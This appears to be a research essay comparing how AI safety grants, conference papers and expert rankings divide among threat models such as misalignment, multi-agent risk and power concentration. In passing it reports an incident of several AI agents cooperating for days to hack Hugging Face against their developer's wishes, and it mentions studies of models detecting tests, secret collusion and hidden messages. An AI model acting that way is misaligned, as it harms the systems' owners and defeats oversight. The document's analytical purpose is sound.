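The programme started with a different view of danger from most funders in this field. Lowey reports that it would first concentrate on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, and leave aside the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. This initially excluded the most extreme versions of all four threat models.

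*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten projects, each of which received C$100,000 for a year. Two dealt with misinformation, and most of the rest with the reliability of AI systems. For example, one team is designing a safety system for automated chemistry laboratories that includes an equivalent of an aircraft's black box. Another project, led by Gillian Hadfield, trains several agents to debate so that they learn to reason about human norms. It addresses both misalignment and questions about groups of agents.

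For the second group, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, which changed the subjects considerably. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists eight projects, at least four of them about misinformation, persuasion or misplaced trust in AI. One project will compare voters who talk repeatedly with the same chatbot to voters who have a single conversation. In another, a team led from the University of British Columbia is developing a way for Indigenous communities to oversee how others use AI and their data.

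A rule about who could lead a project therefore moved the programme towards society-wide problems, although the rule didn't name a threat model. None of the eight descriptions mentions power concentration or gradual disempowerment, though research on political persuasion could help explain how someone might use AI to gain power. Social scientists applied their existing research to AI, as computer scientists and economists had done with their research on interacting agents.

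CIFAR also joined the Alignment Project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four Canadian projects with C$165,000 each for the first year. In the clearest multi-agent project, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to seek guarantees that people can keep control when several agents work together. Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta concerns failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model fails once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so Jiang plans to use statistical methods from fields that already deal with rare events.

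The programme had announced 24 projects by March 2026, including two research networks on dialect bias and fake evidence in courts. The first-year or full grants for the 24 projects total just over C$4 million, about 15% of the C$27 million.

*Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reported in September that the Canadian government would put C$150 million into LawZero and that Germany would add €100 million. Canada's commitment is more than five times the CIFAR programme's budget through 2029. LawZero works mainly on misalignment, so the share of Canadian public money going to that threat model has probably risen sharply, even though CIFAR's open calls became more varied.

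### The United States

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme began in 2023 with a planned budget of about $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy. It funded research on keeping machine-learning systems safe in conditions their developers had not tested. Eligible topics included making these systems withstand extreme events, monitoring them for unexpected behaviour and inspecting their internal workings.

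These methods could help a self-driving car cope with unfamiliar weather just as well as they could help detect a misaligned model. The programme mostly treated safety as a property of an individual system and did not single out multi-agent risk, power concentration or gradual disempowerment.

For AI Forge, NSF and DARPA brought together leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on what national security needs from AI research. This produced a list of 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working properly when someone deliberately attacks it). Universities will lead the projects, with access to the companies' models and computing power.

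The area on control includes groundwork for keeping meaningful human control over future, more capable AI, so it is close to work on misalignment. Adversarial robustness mainly concerns attackers. None of the three areas concerns the gradual loss of human influence. None is devoted to multi-agent risk either, although one of the 15 challenges may touch on it.

AI Forge's three areas also omit power concentration. Better control could make it easier to concentrate power, because an army with AI that reliably obeys its commanders would depend less on soldiers who might refuse an order. Control research can also support rules that prevent abuse, but somebody has to decide whose orders the system should follow, and the three areas do not include that question.

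The programme's organisers plan to revise the challenges every six months, so they could add neglected threat models later. Their choice will probably depend on whether the defence agencies and companies involved see those threats as national security problems.

### Evaluations and award lists

AISI's Challenge Fund requires funded projects to provide regular progress updates and a final report. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) covers how the institute will monitor and evaluate the projects it funds. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) reviews the programme as a whole in 2025, but CIFAR wrote it about its own work. The Canadian government's agreement with CIFAR lists new knowledge, collaboration and the retention of skilled people among its expected results, but does not require an assessment of whether research moved from one threat model to another.

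Without an independent evaluation, award lists are the main evidence. They show that AISI's first programme supported several projects on interacting agents and many on failures in particular sectors, and that CIFAR's second group focused more on society than its first. The lists leave out rejected applications, including more than 280 for Systemic AI Safety Grants, some of which may have been about power concentration. The subject's absence could therefore be due to reviewers' preferences or to a shortage of interested researchers.

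Award lists also reveal little about which research would not have happened without a grant. AISI told Challenge Fund applicants that it would favour such research, which gave them a strong reason to say that theirs qualified. Details about staff are more informative. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, says its Alignment Project grant will pay for five researchers to work full time for two years, on subjects including whether models can tell when someone is testing them. That is a lot of work for one centre, though some of the five might otherwise have studied AI safety with another funder's money.

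## Grant totals compared across threat models

Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown so quickly that a funding call of fixed size makes up a smaller share of the field each year. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. These totals cover more than technical safety research, where its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

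A $10 million fund would equal about 6% of this funder's commitments for 2024, 3% of those for 2025, and 1% of those expected for 2026. A threat model that received $10 million in 2024 would need about $60 million in 2026 for its funding to grow as fast as this funder's commitments.

### The other funders

The figures for other funders are rough estimates from August 2026, and many are guesses from public statements.

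| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | The funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Guess: double the growth in its published total from January to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Guess from $130 million in grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
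| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of a planned range of $20 million to $40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Estimate for a new programme |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Guess, because the total for one call is unpublished |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Double the first half of the year |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | A plan to increase its grants tenfold |

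The columns add up to about $490 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but they include some money twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants. Some of Lightcone Commons' first funding came from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Coefficient Giving.

Some rows also include work outside AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a forum post that sorts SFF's 89 grantees by subject, puts 86% of about $34 million under AI, or roughly $29 million. But the table leaves out government funding and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

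Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71% of the 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 total. Its share may be shrinking even as its budget triples, if the guesses about Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are roughly right.

More funders may not mean more money for neglected threat models. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is prioritizing biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people in this area. Macroscopic Ventures is more promising for multi-agent research. Under an earlier name, it was the Cooperative AI Foundation's original backer, and cooperation between advanced AI systems is still one of its priorities.

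### The multi-agent fund as a share

The joint multi-agent call of June 2026 is the easiest targeted call to compare with these totals because its funders published a maximum of $10 million. That is at most about 1% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit for the year.

That percentage compares two separate sums. For a share of the field, the denominator has to include every funder, and $10 million is about 0.6% of $1.8 billion. The multi-agent grants last one or two years, so the call might pay out only $5 million a year. But many of Coefficient Giving's commitments also cover several years, so annualizing only one figure would be unfair.

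For power concentration, the best figure is the roughly $5.6 million that the Future of Life Institute awarded after its 2024 call. Even counting OpenMined's data-payment system, that was about 3% of Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2024. The same sum in 2026 would be less than 0.6%. Longview has published no total for its call. If it funded ten projects at its usual maximum of $2 million for a year, the $20 million would be about 1% of the field's expected total.

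Individual grants for misalignment research are much larger. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. The guaranteed amount alone is almost 11 times the maximum of the multi-agent call.

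Resolution aims to find principled reasons to expect AI systems that behave well in training and tests to also behave well where people cannot easily check them. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments, use AI to automate much of the research, and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Some of its founders ran the institute's Alignment Project, and others come from Timaeus.

Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Four organisations had together offered the same amount for the whole field of multi-agent safety.

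### Why the figures are only a rough bound

The 1% figure limits the size of one call, but total spending on multi-agent risk could be higher because grants with other names can also fund the subject.

General support is probably the largest source of error. Resolution lists game theory among its interests, including the study of agents that can read each other's code, which Conitzer's lab also works on. If a tenth of Resolution's full grant went to such work, it would receive $16 million, more than the multi-agent call. But Resolution says it is interested because it wants to find out where methods for overseeing AI will settle in practice, so a careful classifier might still count all of this work as misalignment research.

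Redwood is also hard to assign to one threat model. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which several OpenAI agents worked together for days to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved both misalignment, because the agents were acting against their developer's wishes, and coordination between agents. Anyone splitting a grant total between these two threat models has to decide how to divide cases like this.

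Public records are incomplete as well. Manifund (2026) counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025, and 43 worth $85 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Together these exceed the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports, probably because they include policy work and other subjects outside its three categories. For 2026, the public database omits the Resolution grant. Published figures for a single grant can also differ. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives $36 million for Redwood's grant, about half of Coefficient Giving's figure, though this may be only one part of the award.

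Grants would be hard to classify even with a better database. Trace, run by Manifund, tracks $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders and can break it down by cause. But Manifund warns that it had to guess the totals of funders that don't report their donations, and that AI assigned most of the subject tags, some of which may be wrong.

These errors would have to be very large to change the overall comparison. Multi-agent risk, power concentration and gradual disempowerment would together need $180 million to make up 10% of the expected total for 2026. The multi-agent call and the upper end of SFF's budgets for its freedom and fairness tracks add up to $18 million. The other $162 million would have to come from Longview's call and from grants that nobody has labelled as work on these risks. Longview expects to direct enough money to make this possible, but nothing it has published suggests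 that it spends that much in this area.

### Staff time

Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. This affects which projects it funds as well as how many.

When money is scarce, a funder should choose the grants that do the most good per dollar. When staff time is scarce, it should look at the good done per hour of investigation, which is

good per dollar × size of the grant ÷ hours of investigation.

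Suppose a funder could spend 40 hours of staff time on a $500,000 grant to a new group that studies gradual disempowerment, or 80 hours on a $20 million renewal for an established alignment lab. If each dollar does one unit of good at the lab and three at the new group, the renewal produces 250,000 units per hour of staff time and the new grant produces 37,500. A funder without enough staff would choose the renewal, even though it thinks the new group makes better use of each dollar.

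The numbers are invented, but Coefficient Giving's staff describe the same pressure. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 hiring appeal, estimates that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million, and perhaps more than $100 million, in the first year. It would take 100 multi-agent pilot grants of $300,000 each to reach $30 million.

A former grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team made a low-confidence estimate in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full time. The grantmaker regularly saw proposals that might have deserved funding get rejected or long delayed because nobody had time to study them properly. Even a week or so of reading about a subject the team had never examined could turn up exciting opportunities. If so, a few weeks of a grantmaker's attention might help a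 neglected threat model more than a new call for proposals would.

The funding shortage is several years old. *New roles on my team*, an earlier Open Philanthropy recruitment post, described the funder's giving to technical AI safety as far below where it should be.

Some people doubt that staff time is the real obstacle. A commenter on the 2026 appeal named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter also pointed out that SFF gives temporary evaluators a month or two to direct millions of dollars. Either this works and a larger funder could do the same, or it does harm and SFF should stop.

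A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that a good organisation might stay short of money because it wants other donors, because its additional plans fall below the funder's standard, or because it is waiting for staff to reassess it. The staff member also said that new hires on one team would spend most of their time on strategy and recruiting founders rather than judging applications. The reply explains slow growth at Coefficient Giving better than it explains the neglect of particular threats. The commenter's five examples, which included Apollo Research and MATS, were all established groups, so approving the obvious grants faster would still leave newer research areas behind.

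Coefficient Giving has tried to save time. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The funder also encourages its strongest grantees to propose larger budgets. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. These practices get money out quickly, but they mostly help organisations that the staff already know well.

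### The supply of organisations

Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had limited its giving. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, also considers organisations scarcer than money. Its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, about half of what Redwood alone will receive in two years. The average grant was roughly $43,000, a suitable size for one person to test an idea. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. It expects most of its grants to be under $150,000, and its starting money would cover fewer than seven grants of that size. It accepts applications at any time, partly because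 applicants can propose projects that a funder would not have thought to ask for.

Large organisations have an advantage in competing for grants. Resolution's founders expected to raise money more easily as one big group than as several small ones. They planned to bring different lines of alignment research together and share the cost of the security that AI companies may require before giving them access to their best models. They also admitted that they might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers available to start other organisations. Resolution plans to pass on part of its grant to outside alignment research, which may help smaller groups, mostly those working on the same threat model.

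Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. The funder argues that AI needs institutions like aviation's accident investigators, medicine's disease surveillance and finance's independent auditors. It is sending out talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with other organisations.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three levels of funding:

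| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over nine to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Start very large or expand a proven organisation |

Founders can ask for more money as soon as their work is going well, before the first grant runs out. They can also propose ideas outside the funder's list, which gives neglected threat models a route to funding. A few successes would be enough to change those threat models' share of funding. A $20 million seed grant for an organisation that investigates secret loyalties would be twice the size of the multi-agent call.

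Tailwind's rules make some of these organisations easier to fund than others. Coefficient Giving automatically rejects proposals that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. A group that wanted to study how ministries gradually become unable to work without AI would have to explain how this could be catastrophic. The funder is particularly interested in people with experience in machine learning, security, auditing or running organisations, and sees staff at leading AI companies as a promising source of founders. Such people are well qualified to build systems that monitor agents. Research on power concentration also needs lawyers, former officials and political scientists, and an organisation founded by people from an AI company might struggle to convince the public that it can judge that company fairly.

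### What a small share proves

People who worry about neglected threats see these figures as confirmation that such threats are underfunded. A danger that some specialists rank near AI takeover receives perhaps a hundredth as much money, and each large new grant to an alignment group widens the gap.

Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns by moving money between subjects until one more dollar would do about as much good in any of them. Each subject's share of funding then depends on judgments about individual grants, so a small share is no more suspicious than a large one.

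80,000 Hours' doubling rule is one way to compare the two views. Under that rule, an extra dollar does equal good for every threat model only when spending on each is proportional to its scale times its solvability. A threat model should then get 1% of spending if it accounts for 1% of everyone's combined estimates of scale times solvability across all threat models. Someone who thinks power concentration is half as large a problem as misalignment, and a tenth as solvable, should want to spend one dollar on it for every $20 spent on misalignment. That ratio would still be several times what the known grants suggest.

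The rule also implies that each subject's share should stay the same as budgets grow, so if Coefficient Giving's commitments rise sixfold in two years, spending on every subject should too. Defenders of the current split can reply that a young subject cannot grow that fast. It may have a few dozen researchers and no organisation able to hire more, so most of the extra money would go to weak projects or to people relabelling their existing work.

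But a low return on an extra dollar today does not show that a threat model deserves little money in the long run. Before Coefficient Giving's staff recruited founders for some of its best grants, the return on an extra dollar looked poor because there was nothing to spend it on.

### Dependence on one funder

Relying on Coefficient Giving could make its mistakes harder to correct. An adviser to large donors, who has a stake in the question because he or she also runs a fund, argues that adding a second funder of the same size would be better than doubling the first. Many grantees have no other donor who could take over if Coefficient Giving withdrew, so one programme officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives. The adviser has sat in strategy meetings where grantees asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Researchers who expect a cool reception for an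 unfamiliar threat model may never propose the project, which makes it look as if nobody is interested in working on it.

More funders would also bring more mistakes. If several can act alone, the most optimistic one may fund a harmful project that all the others rejected. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a study that teaches people how to seize power with AI, the chance that the study gets funded is 5% with one funder but about 40% with ten independent funders. Having more funders also improves the chances of a good idea that most of them undervalue, since it too needs only one supporter. Which effect matters more depends on how dangerous the research is, so the case for many funders is stronger for studies of cooperation between agents than for detailed plans of a coup.

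The calculation assumes that the funders think independently, but new foundations may hire from the same small group of grantmakers and end up with similar views.

Much of the money for AI safety research may depend on the value of AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, and Coefficient Giving's CEO expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a fall in AI companies' value could shrink the wealth of most of the field's funders at once. Donors who made their fortunes from AI companies may also share those companies' reluctance to pay for research on power concentration.

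Past calls give mixed evidence about how much more money neglected subjects could use. The Cooperative AI Foundation underspent its budget in 2024, which suggests that people were scarcer than money. The Future of Life Institute's apparent overspending on power concentration suggests the opposite, although the OpenMined award explains much of that overspending. The multi-agent call could be a better test if its four funders publish how many strong proposals they rejected for lack of money.

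## Counts of published papers and rankings by experts

Published papers show more directly than grant totals what researchers worked on, regardless of who paid.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A count published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three major machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 subjects.

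| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers. Alignment training, or training models to behave as intended, has 457. Adversarial robustness has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their flaws, has 286. These four subjects make up 73% of the safety papers. Multi-agent safety has 45 papers, or 1.9%.

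The count's summary gives only an eight-year total for multi-agent papers, so it doesn't show whether their share rose. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the 1.9% share mostly reflects those two years. Even if all 45 multi-agent papers had appeared in 2026, they would have made up only 4.5% of that year's safety papers. If the share had stayed at 1.9% throughout, the number of multi-agent papers would still have grown nearly tenfold, from about two in 2023 to 19 in 2026.

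None of the 17 subjects is power concentration or gradual disempowerment. Papers on either would most likely fall under policy and governance (26 papers) or strategy and forecasting (eight). These two subjects make up 1.5% of the total, and many of their 34 papers are probably about something else. The count may also miss some multi-agent work because its safety class centres on advanced AI and misalignment, so the language model could easily have classed a paper on how agents bargain as general capabilities.

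A second search checked the papers' full text for links to known safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in eight. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. By 2026 only 150 of 954 did, so most of the growth came from researchers whom these funders do not usually support.

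A modest funding call could still change the share of papers more than the share of money. If the joint multi-agent call of June 2026 paid for 33 pilot projects at $300,000 each, and each led to one paper at these conferences, those papers would equal 3.3% of the safety papers counted so far for 2026. The call is about 0.6% of funders' expected spending that year.

### Three editions of the Shallow review

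The *Shallow review of technical AI safety* is an annual list of research agendas, with notes on who works on each. One of its writers, Gavin, opened the 2023 edition by arguing that nobody can improve how a field divides its resources without knowing how it divides them now. The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), kept mostly the same format, but the third changed it considerably.

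| Edition | Links | Entries closest to the neglected threat models | Funders named for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 200 | Interactions between language models; hierarchical agency; the Center on Long-Term Risk; FOCAL; a formal theory of disempowerment | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Polaris Ventures, Manifund |
| 2024 | About 300 | Hierarchical agency; the Center on Long-Term Risk; FOCAL; pluralistic alignment and collective intelligence | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Polaris Ventures, Cooperative AI Foundation, Foresight Institute, Community Foundation Ireland |
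| 2025 | About 800 | Six agendas under the heading "Multi-agent first" | No funding totals |

In 2023 the section on cooperation between AI systems had two entries. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how conflict involving AI could cause extreme suffering, had about 15 staff, and Conitzer's lab FOCAL had seven. Gavin named Polaris Ventures as FOCAL's funder and, less certainly, as the center's. The Swiss nonprofit that first backed the Cooperative AI Foundation was later renamed Polaris, so this small area may have depended heavily on one donor. By 2024 both groups had at least one other funder.

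Jan Kulveit's group had two entries in 2023, with about four people on each and funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One covered how language models influence one another, for example through manipulation. The other, hierarchical agency, covered how a whole made of many agents relates to its parts, including how to stop the whole from crushing parts that are friendly to humans. The group was working on these related questions more than a year before it published its paper on gradual disempowerment.

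The 2023 edition also lists two researchers, Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner, who received $60,300 through Manifund to define disempowerment precisely enough to use in practice. In 2024 both co-authored a paper with Yoshua Bengio on whether a cautious predictor could prevent an AI agent from doing harm, a topic closer to misalignment than to disempowerment. Among the agendas with public results in the 2025 edition, none is named after disempowerment. The nearest is "Aligning what?", which is about aligning institutions, economies and cultures that use AI and has 13 listed outputs.

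Multi-agent work appears to have grown most. The new section has six agendas and lists 62 outputs, about 8% of all the links in the 2025 edition. Two of the agendas, on theory and tools for aligning several AI systems, list 12 outputs each, together about 3% of the links. But much of the section is about how to represent the values of many people, which the 2024 edition called pluralistic alignment. That work can help with disagreements between humans without making groups of AI agents safer.

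Changes in method make it hard to measure the field's growth. *Methodology*, which explains how the writers compiled the 2025 edition, attributes the jump from about 300 links to about 800 both to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. At that rate 300 links would have become 360, so the more thorough search probably accounts for most of the other 440.

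The 2025 edition also groups research by type of solution more than by the people who lead it. The Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL no longer have their own entries, so readers cannot follow their size from year to year. Even the first two editions are hard to compare. The 2023 edition gives the center's income for a year, about £3.4 million, while the 2024 edition gives its publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, $1.3 million, so the lower figure does not mean that the center lost money.

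A comparison of only the cooperation sections would miss some relevant work listed under other headings. The 2024 edition lists papers on secret collusion between AI agents in its red-teaming section, and the 2025 edition has a separate agenda for tests of hidden messages.

### Research outside the counts

All three editions leave out most research on policy and strategy. Gavin excluded governance from the first edition because it already gets attention, and the third also excludes misuse and indirect risks. Power concentration is missing largely because of these exclusions. Legal and economic studies of power concentration or gradual disempowerment mostly appear in journals and think-tank reports that a count of machine-learning papers does not cover.

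Conference counts also exclude preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where a large part of AI safety research appears. They miss more of some subjects than others. For example, the conference count has only nine papers on AI control in eight years, while the 2025 *Shallow review* lists 22 outputs on control from one year. If multi-agent researchers publish at these conferences less often than interpretability researchers, the true share of multi-agent research is higher than 1.9%.

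AI companies publish only some of their research. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the conference papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. A company may have good reasons to keep its tests of interacting agents private, since they could reveal weaknesses in products already in use. If it does, nobody outside the company can tell whether it neglects the subject.

### The delay between a grant and a paper

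Open Philanthropy's technical call closed in April 2025, so much of the money probably reached researchers in the second half of that year. A six-month project would have ended in the first half of 2026, and a two-year project would end in 2027. Conference review adds several more months. ICML 2026, the latest conference in the count, stopped taking submissions early in 2026, so it could include only the fastest of these projects.

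Similar estimates for the other calls give a rough idea of which ones could have affected published research by late 2026.

| Call or grants | When work could start | Possible trace by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation's grants up to 2024 | 2021 to 2024 | Papers from most projects |
| FLI's call on power concentration | About 2025 | Early results, mostly outside machine-learning conferences |
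| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2025 | Early papers |
| Open Philanthropy's technical call | Mid-2025 | Papers from short projects, mainly on misalignment |
| UK Alignment Project | About early 2026 | Very few papers, all on misalignment |
| Longview Philanthropy's call on power concentration | 2026 | Almost none |
| Joint multi-agent call | Late 2026 | None |
| Foresight Institute's call on human empowerment | 2027 | None |

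Among the calls devoted to a neglected threat model, only the Cooperative AI Foundation's and FLI's are old enough to judge by their publications. For the two largest newer calls, the 2026 figures are a baseline for measuring later papers. Most papers from the joint multi-agent call should appear in 2027 or later.

Research can also grow before the grants arrive. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history based on a dataset of 323 events, describes funding and research attention as rising at different times, often years apart. In AI governance, funding rose before publications did. In interpretability, the number of preprints rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset records only about $1 million in grants for the subject. That surely understates the funding, because companies and general grants pay for much of the work. Still, a funder who issued a call for interpretability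 proposals in 2023 would have seen rapid growth afterwards whether or not the call had any effect.

### A survey of technical priorities

Paper counts cannot show which subjects deserve more work. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research for *Expert Survey* (2025), which they wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Only 53 took part, and each rated areas in their own field.

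The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each scale.

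| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
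| 7 | Multi-agent measurement and evaluation | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| 11 | Safety and unexpected behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |
| 17 | Collusion and collective behaviour | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 |
| 18 | Network effects among agents | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 |
| 56 | Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 3.00 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
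| 64 | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 9.80 |
| 75 | Biases of the algorithms that train models | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Every area in the survey's multi-agent category ranked in the top 30. The experts were less impressed by mechanism design, which includes the kind of rules and contracts that Tewolde studies. They thought funding would bring some progress but doubted that success would prevent much severe harm.

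Very few experts rated each area. Three rated the importance of the top area, and seven rated multi-agent measurement. If one of those seven had scored its importance one point lower, multi-agent measurement would have fallen from seventh place to tenth. Specialists may also overrate their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had led the papers used as examples of each area, and their references include papers led by Conitzer and Foerster, both advisers to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Some of the support for multi-agent research could therefore have come from people with a stake in its funding.

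"Methods for mitigating power concentration in AI" and all the areas in fairness, ethics and privacy were on the list but got too few ratings to rank. The lack of a ranking does not mean that experts thought power concentration unimportant. Of the 43 participants who described their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7% named policy or governance. The survey also deliberately left out governance and social research, where much of the work on power concentration and gradual disempowerment belongs.

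A different panel of experts did assess the danger itself, judging 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). For five of the risks, including power centralisation, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% even if society takes practical steps to reduce it. Another of the five was inequality and unemployment, which overlaps with the economic side of gradual disempowerment. These estimates support the complaint about neglect more directly than the technical survey does, but they don't show whether research could lower the risks. All 24 risks were also above 5%, so the experts did not regard power centralisation as uniquely dangerous.

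### The Singapore Consensus

Since 2025, scientists, companies and governments have also drawn up shared research priorities at meetings in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of the first meeting and divided technical research into three broad areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use.

The second report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added societal resilience as a fourth area. It covers monitoring AI across society, responding to incidents, and building the infrastructure and institutions that agents need. The stated reason is that growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse show that prevention alone is not enough.

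Interacting agents also became more prominent. The 2026 report calls for adversarial tests of several agents working together and for ways to monitor groups of agents after deployment. A companion report on managing agents lists multi-agent stability among its ten principles and describes practice in this area as less mature than in others. Casper and Mindermann say agents drew new attention because of their rapid deployment in 2025 and early 2026.

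Society-wide risks also became more prominent, but the new area is mainly about helping society withstand attacks and failures, which is closer to emergency planning than to work on gradual disempowerment. A hospital could recover quickly from an AI-assisted cyberattack and still gradually lose the staff who know how to run it without AI. None of the report's main headings covers that kind of loss or power concentration.

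Part of the gap may reflect who contributed to the report, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and government bodies in several countries. They can all agree that nobody should use AI to make a biological weapon, but they would find it harder to agree on how to stop one of their own governments or companies from gaining too much power. Their consensus is therefore a poor guide to how much that second danger matters.

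### Agreement between funders and experts

Funders sought research on multi-agent risk that was close to what technical experts considered lacking. O'Brien and colleagues recommended multi-agent test environments as a good use of less than $10 million within two years. A year later, the joint call offered up to $10 million for grants of one or two years and emphasized realistic simulations of many agents. The survey is not among the call's three listed sources, though the two drew on some of the same researchers. The call's sections on agent identity and binding agreements match the experts' ranking less well because they include mechanism design as well as security, which the experts rated more highly.

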